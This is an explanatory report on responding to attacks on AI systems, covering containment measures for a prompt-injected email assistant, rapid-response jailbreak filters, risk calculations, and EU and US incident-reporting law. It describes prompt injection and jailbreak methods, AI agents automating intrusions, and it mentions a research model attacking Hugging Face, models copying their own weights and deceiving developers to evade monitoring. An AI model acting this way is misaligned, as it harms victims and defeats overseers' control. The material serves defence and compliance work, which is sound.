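The flaw was in ordinary server code, which saved uploaded files without checking that they stayed in the right folder, and the default setup did not require a login. The maintainers fixed the flaw in the public source code on 19 October, but on 21 November users still had no corrected version to install, and the newest release dated from 2024. The flaw received its CVE record that same week, with a severity score of 9.8. CISA added it to the KEV catalogue on 23 November and told US federal agencies to deal with it by 26 November. Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) points out that the deadline bound only federal civilian agencies, so universities and hospitals elsewhere had to set their own. By 26 November, Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) was advising users to upgrade to version 0.8.8.

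The KEV entry came 74 days after Amazon found the attackers' server. An organisation that waited for an official trigger would have been open to attack for all that time, and for about the first five weeks the flaw had not been fixed even in the source code. A firewall rule that blocked strangers from reaching the vulnerable server would have stopped this attack from outside without a patch. The system's owner could not have known about the flaw, but could have noticed that anyone on the internet could reach a program with no login, which was reason enough to act, as it was with ShadowRay.

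On 30 November, CISA issued a general alert about this kind of attack, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The alert reports "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It names Cairn and four similar tools, all of which use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. CISA's main finding is that the tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations, while the methods and the vulnerabilities they exploit remain the same. The usual defences therefore still apply, but defenders have less time to use them.

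CISA also recommends naming in advance the people who may carry out containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested. An attack that takes 11 minutes can be over before anyone reaches a manager. Zorz (2026) notes in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that attackers give up stealth to gain this speed. CISA advises defenders to look for bursts of high-volume activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.

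The alert is good evidence that these attacks are happening but weak evidence of how common they are. In *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, Greig (2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had been affected. Defenders sometimes act first. According to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, Google discovered an attack that criminals had apparently developed with AI and stopped them before they could use it on a large scale.

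### Quick measures, from least to most disruptive

The table compares seven measures for the email assistant. The times are rough estimates for when the companies involved have already prepared and tested each measure.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Who can do it | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs or outputs | Minutes for a fixed rule; hours or days for a retrained filter | AI developer or software company; the accountancy firm can filter its own mail | Some legitimate messages blocked | Reworded attacks |
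| Limit the rate of requests | Minutes | Whoever runs the service | Delays for heavy users | Slow attacks, and attacks that work first time |
| Withdraw a tool or permission | Minutes | Software company for a tool; accountancy firm for access to its accounts | Staff do that task by hand | The model can still mislead its user or misuse other tools |
| Require human approval | Minutes if the product has the option; days or weeks if engineers must build it | Software company or accountancy firm | Staff time on every action | Approvals that nobody reads properly |
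| Return to an earlier model | Minutes to hours | AI developer; software company if it can choose the version | Lost performance; old faults return | Weaknesses that both versions share |
| Suspend the assistant | Minutes | Accountancy firm for itself; software company for everyone; cloud host if the contract allows | All work done by hand for a time | Stolen data and passwords; other routes into the firm |
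| Shut it down for good | Minutes to switch off; weeks to move customers elsewhere | Software company | The product, its income and customers' reliance on it | The same, plus any copies of the model outside its control |

Filters are the first measure to try because most users barely notice a good one. A fixed rule, such as blocking one sender or file type, suits a specific attack. Warning the model in its system prompt is an even lighter measure. In tests described by The Hacker News, a one-paragraph warning reduced the spread of a hostile message between AI agents to near zero. Such a warning is worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but it is a poor measure to rely on alone, since adaptive attacks beat the prompt-based defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

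Filters can also obstruct the people responding to an incident, as the safeguards on commercial models did at Hugging Face. A company that tightens its filters in an emergency should make sure its own responders have another tool.

A rate limit works best when an attacker needs many attempts. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time, cutting the number of independent attempts from 100 to ten lowers the chance of at least one success from 87% to 18%. A rate limit also greatly slows password guessing of the kind the Cairn agents tried. It would have done little against EchoLeak, which needed a single email. An attacker with many accounts can also stay below a per-account limit.

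Withdrawing a tool is often the best measure against prompt injection, because ordinary code can enforce it whatever the model writes. Removing any one of the three features Willison listed is enough to block data theft like EchoLeak: access to private data, text from strangers, or a way to send information out. The accountancy firm might keep summaries and searches but turn off sending and web links. CISA and its partner agencies recommend limiting agents' access and autonomy from the start, and a firm that has done so will have fewer permissions to withdraw in a hurry.

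Human approval preserves more of the service but takes up people's time. If the assistant drafts 400 replies a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, someone must spend more than three hours a day checking them. Approval works well for rare, important actions, but people stop reading carefully when they have hundreds of routine ones to approve. It also protects only against the actions a person sees, so an accountant who checks each outgoing email will not notice that a hostile message has altered a search or a calendar entry.

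Returning to an earlier model helps when the latest update introduced the problem, for instance through poisoned data. It does not fix a weakness that earlier models share, and it can make matters worse if the earlier model resists attacks less well, as Claude Opus 4.8 did compared with Fable 5. The software company should also test the earlier model with the current system prompt and filters, because engineers may have adjusted them for the newer model.

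Suspending or shutting down the assistant prevents it from doing further harm but does not undo what has happened. An attacker who has already copied a password can keep using it after the assistant is off, so responders also have to replace exposed credentials. Switching off a machine can also destroy evidence held in its memory. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, summarises guidance that CISA published with its June directive on security updates. The guidance advises working out the scope of an urgent case within two hours of a new KEV entry and starting containment between six and 24 hours after the entry, in coordination with evidence collection. Those times suit a flaw that may have exposed a system. When an agent is sending out clients' files, six hours is too long, so a responder should cut the machine's network connection immediately but leave the machine running.

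Some systems are also dangerous to turn off. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos gives Zurier the example of someone at a small water utility who receives an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. The accountancy firm can go back to writing its own emails for a day, but a hospital that depends on an AI system needs a tested alternative before it can realistically suspend that system.

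Retraining can take weeks or months because the AI developer has to collect examples, train the model, test it for new faults and release it. If the model's weights are private, only the developer can do this. The new model may still fail when someone rewords the attack. Retraining is therefore better suited to replacing an emergency measure later. For example, the software company might withdraw the sending tool today and restore it when a new model resists the attack well enough.

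### Blocking a class of jailbreaks from a few examples

Retraining a filter is much faster than retraining the model behind it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a manufacturer could gain by retraining its filter as soon as it discovered a new jailbreak. People had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release, so the researchers proposed watching for successful jailbreaks and using the first few to block others of the same kind.

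The experiment used six known jailbreak strategies. Some disguised a harmful request in code or fiction, and others led the model towards it over several messages. The researchers gave each defence one or a few successful examples of every strategy. They then tested it on new attacks of the same kind and on variants not covered by the examples, such as the same strategy with a different code.

A handful of examples is too little to train a filter, so a language model first wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each strategy aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this step "proliferation". They compared five ways of using the imitations:

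- writing text-matching rules that block similar inputs
- training the filter further on the attacks and on harmless messages
- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the inputs
- showing the filter the most similar known attacks each time it checks an input
- adding a protective instruction to the end of the user's message.

They tried these methods with three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Training the filter further worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average, and that of unseen variants by 93.6%. The text-matching rules also did well against familiar attacks but were much weaker against variants. Most of the benefit of further training depended on the imitations. Without them, the best method let through 12% of attacks across both groups, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. The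 retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

These results are impressive, but the test was rather favourable to the defence. Peng and colleagues assumed that a manufacturer could recognise a harmful answer after sending it, and so find the first examples of a jailbreak. If a jailbreak goes unnoticed, the manufacturer has no examples with which to update the filter. The researchers also chose the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the updated filter and look for what it misses. They acknowledged that attackers who knew the technique might find ways around it.

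Later results support that caution. The adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025 usually got past the filters, and the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.6 brought only a modest improvement in its computer-use test. None of these tests measured a filter that its maker kept updating during the attack, so they do not refute rapid response. They do suggest that each update delays attackers for only a limited time, which they will use to look for a way around it.

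Peng and colleagues expected rapid response to work best when each failure does little harm and an attacker needs long access to a jailbroken model. If someone is using a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the manufacturer can block the jailbreak after the first few and prevent most of the damage. But if a single answer could help someone build a weapon, the manufacturer needs strong protection beforehand, because responding after the first success is too late.

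### Comparing the cost of acting and waiting

A small calculation can help in choosing a measure. Write *n* for the number of attacks a day, *p* for the share that succeed, *L* for the loss from each success and *c* for the daily cost of the measure. The expected total cost per day is

*c* + *n* × *p* × *L*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the email assistant can now send routine replies without approval. It faces two prompt injection attempts a day, 30% succeed, and each success costs €5,000. Doing nothing has an expected cost of €3,000 a day. Withdrawing the sending tool costs €2,000 a day in staff time and reduces the success rate to 3%, because a hostile email may still mislead an employee who reads the assistant's summary. Shutdown costs €24,000 a day and prevents all the attacks. The last column shows the totals if someone publishes the attack and attempts rise tenfold.

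| Option | Cost of the measure per day | Total with 2 attacks a day | Total with 20 attacks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | €0 | €3,000 | €30,000 |
| Withdraw the sending tool | €2,000 | €2,300 | €5,000 |
| Shut down | €24,000 | €24,000 | €24,000 |

Withdrawing the tool is cheapest in both cases, though at first only by €700 a day. After publication, shutdown costs almost five times as much as withdrawing the tool, but a manager who compared it only with doing nothing would choose it because it is cheaper than inaction. Each measure should therefore be compared with the next best measure, not just with inaction. On these numbers, shutdown becomes the best choice only above about 147 attacks a day.

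On the same figures, each hour spent deciding whether to withdraw the tool costs about €29 before an attack is published and about €1,040 afterwards. A three-hour meeting is reasonable before publication but expensive after it, so the firm should prepare its decision in advance and act on it when an attack is published.

### Where the calculation fails

The most common difficulty is that nobody knows how often attacks succeed. A firm can count only the attacks it notices, and the successful ones may be the hardest to notice. It can partly avoid the problem by calculating the success rate at which its decision would change. With two attacks a day, withdrawing the tool is worthwhile if more than 23% would otherwise succeed. The team then only has to judge whether the true rate is above or below 23%, which is easier than estimating it exactly. If the evidence doesn't settle that, the firm can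 choose a measure that is easy to reverse and run tests while it is in place.

Rare catastrophes are a worse problem, because an average can hide them. Suppose one successful attack in 10,000 exposes every client's records and costs €100 million. This adds €10,000 to the expected loss from each success, so the firm should include it even though it will probably never happen. But an accountancy firm cannot pay €100 million, and the expected loss does not show the risk that the firm goes out of business. If it does nothing and 0.6 attacks succeed a day, it has about a 2.2% chance of ruin in a year. Withdrawing the tool cuts that to about 0.2%. The firm might reasonably set a maximum acceptable chance of ruin first, then compare costs only among the measures that stay within it.

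A correct calculation can also lead to the wrong decision if the harm falls on other people. Suppose clients bear €4,000 of each €5,000 loss. The firm's own expected loss from doing nothing is then €600 a day, while withdrawing the tool costs it €2,060. A firm that counts only its own losses will leave the tool on, even though withdrawing it would leave the firm and its clients better off overall. Legal duties and compensation can shift the clients' losses back to the firm, but a responsible team should count them in any case. The same applies to a manufacturer whose product exposes thousands of deployers, each of which sees only a small part of the total harm.

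### Severity levels and decision trees

Most organisations use severity levels or decision trees rather than estimating losses for every flaw. Severity levels sort flaws by how bad their effects could be. In a decision tree, the answers to a few questions lead to an action or a deadline.

Microsoft (2023) added AI flaws to its severity classification in August 2023. It rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click on something, the rating drops one level to important. Data poisoning is critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users or shows them content, and low if the poisoning affects only the attacker. The ratings depend more on the consequences for people than on the technique, which makes them useful for triage. One weakness is that the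 classification excludes system prompt extraction, even though Microsoft's own work on AI agents describes how much such a leak can help an attacker.

A severity level may not show how urgent a flaw is. Red Hat, a software company, also rates flaws in the AI models it supplies on a four-level scale, and does not change a rating when somebody releases a working attack. In the invented example above, the rating would stay the same when the expected loss rose from €3,000 to €30,000. A stable rating is a reasonable way to describe a flaw, but a response team also needs a measure that changes with events.

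A decision tree can help an organisation decide how quickly to repair a flaw. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes one with four possible decisions. "Track" means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means doing the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and repairing it sooner, and "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and repairing it as soon as possible. The decision depends on whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack, how much essential work depends on the product and how the public could suffer. For the last factor, CISA's *SSVC Calculator* includes physical and other harm to people outside the organisation, which a firm would miss if it considered only its own losses.

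CISA's June directive uses a simpler version with four yes-or-no questions. The table rearranges the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. "Check" means the agency must also investigate whether attackers have already compromised the system.

| Situation | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
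|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not publicly reachable | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, publicly reachable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not publicly reachable | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| In KEV, publicly reachable | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

An agency can sometimes extend its deadline by quickly taking a system off the public internet. If a listed flaw gives attackers total control but is hard to exploit automatically, the deadline moves from three days to 14. If attackers can automate the attack, the deadline stays at three days, because an intruder already inside the network could still exploit the flaw.

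The questions work less well for AI flaws than for ordinary security flaws. CERT/CC's definition of partial control includes attacks that have only a low random chance of gaining total control. That makes sense when an attacker gets one attempt, but an attacker can easily email a prompt injection many times, so an analyst should judge the likely result of all the emails together.

The decision trees also require information that is often missing. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found that only 45.8% of CVE entries came with the answers about automation and control, which leaves agencies to work out the rest. A prompt injection flaw in a service that the manufacturer runs may have no CVE identifier, and without one it cannot enter the KEV catalogue, however many people are exploiting it. For such flaws, a deployer has to answer the same questions from its own logs and whatever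 the manufacturer discloses.

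## What the law requires of manufacturers

A deployer often relies on the manufacturer to tell it that attackers are exploiting an AI product, especially one that runs on the manufacturer's servers. Until recently, companies shared information about vulnerabilities largely voluntarily, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues explain in *Get Ready*, a guide from the law firm Skadden. That changed in the EU on 11 September 2026, when the reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) began to apply. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act add duties for some AI manufacturers. Each law has a different trigger, so a single event may require several reports or none.

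### The Cyber Resilience Act

The CRA sets cybersecurity rules for "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) says the CRA covers practically all network-enabled information technology. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. In the email assistant example, the manufacturer is the software company.

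Article 14 requires a manufacturer to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if reliable evidence shows that someone with malicious intent has used it against a system whose owner had not given permission. An incident is severe if it damages, or could damage, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it has let, or could let, malicious code into the product or a user's systems.

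The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event, naming the product and, where known, the EU countries where it is available. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, the manufacturer sends a fuller notification with the general nature of the event and the steps that it and its users can take. A final report adds the severity, impact and details of the fix. For a vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" is available. For a severe incident, it is due one month after the manufacturer submits the 72-hour notification.

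Manufacturers file these reports on a single online platform run by the EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA). Each report goes to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) in the country where the manufacturer takes most of its cybersecurity decisions, and normally to ENISA at the same time. If the manufacturer has no establishment in the EU, the report goes to the CSIRT in the country where its authorised representative is. If it has no representative, the country is determined by the location of its main importer, then its main distributor and finally most of its users.

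The manufacturer must also tell affected users what has happened and how they can protect themselves. Article 14 sets no deadline in hours for this, but the CSIRT can inform users itself if the manufacturer is too slow. The notice need not be public. Under a March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a manufacturer may limit technical details to the customers concerned if publication would help attackers.

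### When the clock starts

The Commission published its final guidance on 27 July 2026. It is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but national regulators are likely to follow it.

According to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), an article by the German security firm Schutzwerk, a manufacturer must assess any warning, such as a customer's complaint or a news story, without delay. The reporting period starts only when the manufacturer "becomes aware", which happens when that assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has compromised the product's security.

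This gives a manufacturer some room to stall. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, notes that the reporting platform does not record when a manufacturer became aware, so the company needs its own dated records to show that it acted promptly. With AI flaws, it is harder to tell when a manufacturer became aware. A prompt injection that works on one attempt in 50 may take days to reproduce, but logs that show the assistant sending files to a stranger can be convincing evidence on the first day. It would be hard to defend a company that waits until it can reproduce the flaw perfectly before it considers itself aware.

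Many serious flaws are not "actively exploited". Schutzwerk cites an example from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, in which a flaw with a published working attack does not qualify because nobody has observed the attack in use. EchoLeak would probably not have needed a report, despite its severity score of 9.3, because researchers found it and there was no evidence of malicious use.

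The guidance also limits when the software company must report flaws in third-party components, which in the email assistant include the rented model and probably dozens of code libraries. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the company must report a flaw in a component only if attackers have exploited it in the assistant. From December 2027, the company must also tell whoever maintains the component about the flaw, unless it can confirm that they already know.

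A manufacturer's duty to fix vulnerabilities ends with a product's support period, but its duty to report continues, so it may have to report attacks on a flaw it no longer has to repair. The reporting duty also covers products sold before September 2026. A manufacturer need not report a vulnerability if it knew before 11 September that attackers were exploiting it, but it must do so if it knew only about the vulnerability and learns of the attacks later.

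### A timeline for the email assistant

Suppose the software company also sells the email assistant as a desktop program, and an attacker uses prompt injection to steal tax returns. The events below are invented, but the deadlines follow Article 14.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 October, 09:00 | A customer reports that the assistant has sent tax returns to a stranger | The company must investigate immediately |
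| Tuesday 6 October, 14:00 | Logs show that the assistant followed an instruction hidden in an attacker's email | The company is now aware, and the clock starts |
| Wednesday 7 October, 14:00 | 24 hours have passed | Early warning due |
| Friday 9 October, 14:00 | 72 hours have passed; the company submits its notifications | Notifications due |
| Monday 12 October | An update withdraws the sending tool | A mitigating measure is available |
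| Monday 26 October | 14 days have passed since the update | Final report on the vulnerability due |
| Monday 9 November | One month has passed since the notifications | Final report on the severe incident due |
| Monday 30 November | The AI developer releases a model that resists the attack better | No new deadline |

The theft counts as both kinds of event because the assistant failed to protect sensitive data and an attacker exploited a vulnerability to get it. An attack on a customer does not always count as a severe incident. In the BSI's other example, ransomware on a customer's network does not count because it cannot affect the security of the manufacturer's product.

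The final report on the vulnerability is due even though nobody has removed the underlying weakness. Under Article 14, a mitigating measure such as withdrawing the tool is enough to start the 14 days. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* web page mentions only a "corrective measure", which might suggest that a manufacturer without a full fix can wait indefinitely. Including mitigating measures is sensible for AI, since many final reports would otherwise never be due.

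It also means the last compulsory report may arrive while the model is still vulnerable. The CSIRT can request an interim update where necessary, but Article 14 does not require another report when a better fix appears. It is unclear whether advice to switch off a feature counts as an available measure. A cautious manufacturer would count the reporting deadline from the first measure its users can apply.

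### Is a hosted chatbot a product?

The example uses a desktop program because the CRA does not cover every online service. According to the guidance, the Act covers software only if users obtain it and run it on their own systems. An app downloaded to a phone is a product with digital elements, but a web application used only through a browser normally isn't. A chatbot that exists only as a website is therefore outside the Act, and the same reasoning appears to exclude a model that customers reach only over the internet.

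Adding an app can bring a company's servers within the law's scope. Remote data processing is part of a product if it happens at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed the software or had it developed under its responsibility. A chatbot's phone app can do very little without the model on the company's servers. If the same company makes the app and the model, the servers are part of the product, and a flaw in them is reportable even if the chatbot's website also uses them.

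The law is harder to apply to a rented model. Schutzwerk treats a general-purpose storage service from an outside supplier as a dependency rather than part of the product, because the manufacturer did not develop it. The AI developer's model fits that description. On that reading, the software company would be responsible for what happens in its assistant, while the AI developer might have no duty under Article 14 to report the same flaw. CMS, a law firm, also thinks it makes little legal difference whether a business adds AI through a commercial service or an open-source model.

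Two customers could thus suffer the same attack through the same model, and the CRA would require a report only for the customer who had installed an app. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points out that many hosted services are covered by other EU laws, including the NIS2 directive and, in finance, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. But those laws focus mainly on significant incidents in a service, and an exploited flaw may not cause one.

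### Is a jailbreak an exploited vulnerability?

The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A jailbreak could fit this definition, but the reporting duty applies only when a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission. Someone who jailbreaks an open model on their own computer owns the system, so they have permission. A customer who gets a hosted chatbot to write fraudulent emails is misusing the manufacturer's system but has not broken into it.

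On the better reading, a jailbreak of this sort is not reportable. OpenAI similarly does not assign CVE identifiers to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is different if it exposes another customer's records or makes an agent run an attacker's commands on someone else's machine. A successful prompt injection against the email assistant is clearly reportable, because the attacker uses the accountancy firm's system without its permission.

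Others could argue for a wider reading, since refusal is a function that the manufacturer builds into its product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission may address the overlap between the CRA and the AI Act in later guidance. In the meantime, Article 15 of the CRA lets a manufacturer report a vulnerability voluntarily.

### Who answers for open weights?

The CRA may hold nobody responsible for weights that a developer publishes free of charge. Free and open-source software counts as being on the market only if its supplier charges for it or otherwise uses it to make money, such as by promoting a paid service. A developer that does neither is probably not a manufacturer. It may be an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers.

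Many "open" models do not meet the Act's definition of free and open-source software, because their licences restrict what people may do with them. The definition also refers to source code, and it is uncertain how the definition applies to model weights, which are numbers stored in a file.

Responsibility is much clearer when a company builds the weights into a product and sells it under its own name, because that company is then the manufacturer of the whole product, including the parts it downloaded. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a manufacturer need not report a flaw in an open-source component to the original maintainer if it has made its own copy of the component and no longer relies on the maintainer for fixes. A company that heavily adapts an open model could be in this position, so the original developer might never hear about a flaw that other products share.

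### What manufacturers must fix, and the fines

The duty to fix reported vulnerabilities is separate from Article 14 and starts on 11 December 2027, along with most of the rest of the Act. Manufacturers will have to handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They will also have to keep each security update available for at least ten years and have a policy for coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

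Manufacturers must also sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, if their risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. Read literally, the requirement might prohibit most AI agents, because prompt injection is a known vulnerability that no manufacturer can remove. But the draft guidance lets manufacturers weigh how severe a vulnerability is, how easily attackers can exploit it and what harm it could do.

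However, the manufacturer cannot use cost or its own appetite for risk to justify leaving a risk unaddressed. Orrick explains that if the available measures do not deal with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. The software company might have to sell its assistant without automatic sending, even if keeping that feature would cost less. The manufacturer also cannot simply leave customers to manage the risk. In Schutzwerk's example of a monitoring and control product, a warning to use the product only on trusted networks does not replace a login on the control interface.

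A manufacturer must reassess a product's compliance after a "substantial modification", which is an update that changes the product's intended purpose or adds risks that the original assessment did not foresee. Even a security update can qualify. Replacing a model with a better-trained one might not, but connecting the assistant to a new outside service could.

The maximum fine for breaking these rules, including Article 14, is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 7 (Art. 63 - 65)*. Under the same text, small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, and open-source stewards cannot be fined at all. The article on fines appears to apply only from 11 December 2027, so a manufacturer that reports late before then breaks the law but may avoid a fine under the CRA.

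### The AI Act and high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. The email assistant isn't a high-risk system, but the recruiter's system that scores CVs would be.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to and control data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. This wording allows for cases where a manufacturer can only mitigate an attack.

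According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a high-risk product that meets the CRA's essential requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The manufacturer must show this in the product's EU declaration of conformity. The requirements for accuracy and robustness remain separate, so the manufacturer of the CV system could meet the cybersecurity rules and still break the AI Act if the system often ranks candidates wrongly even when nobody is attacking it.

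Article 73 requires manufacturers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

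This definition requires actual harm but no attacker, so it resembles NIST's AI-induced incident more than a cybersecurity incident. The manufacturer must report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred as soon as it finds that the system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is 15 days after the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident, or ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaking the rules on high-risk systems can cost €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

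The manufacturer must also investigate. Until it has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This rule could conflict with quickly restoring an earlier model, so responders should first save the current model version, its system prompt and the logs.

These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Article 73 depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so in practice its reporting duty begins when the other high-risk rules do.

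### The most capable general-purpose models

The amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Manufacturers of these models must test them, including by attacking them. They must also reduce the risks, protect the models and the machines that run them, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

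The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents. A company that signs the Code must report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within 15. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the Code with Chinese and American rules.

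The Code is voluntary, but a manufacturer that does not sign it must show compliance with Article 55 in another way. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Incidents that must be reported within five days include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. Article 73 would require a report of these incidents only if some further harm resulted.

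People who modify an open model rarely take on these duties. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, someone becomes the manufacturer of a modified general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Llama 2 for under $200, which buys far less computing power than that. A person who did the same to a model with systemic risk could make it much more dangerous without falling under Article 55.

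### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and the intrusions at Hugging Face and three other organisations soon became its first major test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the report, adds that the AI Office had considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

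Stanciuc (2026) wrote on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies and could open formal investigations that month. The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence under Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a manufacturer puts a system or model on the market. Both companies were running internal tests, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

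There are good arguments against a broad exemption. Article 2 does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the models attacked real organisations. The companies can reply that the Act defines such testing as testing a manufacturer plans to do outside a laboratory or simulation, and that they had intended to keep their models inside one. The exemption is also harder to use for a model already on sale at the time of the test. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a general-purpose model's life as beginning with its main training run, which implies that some duties apply before release.

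The Commission's position is stronger when a manufacturer already has models on the EU market. The manufacturer must protect those models and manage their systemic risks, and poorly isolated test systems are evidence of how well it does so. The AI Office could examine how the manufacturer isolates its test systems without deciding that every internal test falls under the Act. Only a formal decision, and probably a court case, can settle how far the exemption extends.

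### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

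- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

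A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so the threshold for reporting is very high. Under the first category, a developer need not report the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt, although a signatory of the EU's Code would have five days to report it. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it would be reportable only if the models' behaviour met the test for deception. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

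### New York's RAISE Act and federal law

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Later amendments brought its wording closer to SB 53's, but developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

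A company that operates in both states will probably follow New York's deadline for any incident that both laws cover. One report may not satisfy both laws, since each state has its own authority and form.

President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 opposing state regulation of AI and directing the Justice Department to challenge some state laws in court. Zhang and colleagues note that such an order generally cannot override these laws without an act of Congress. A developer should therefore plan to comply with the state laws unless Congress or a court decides otherwise.

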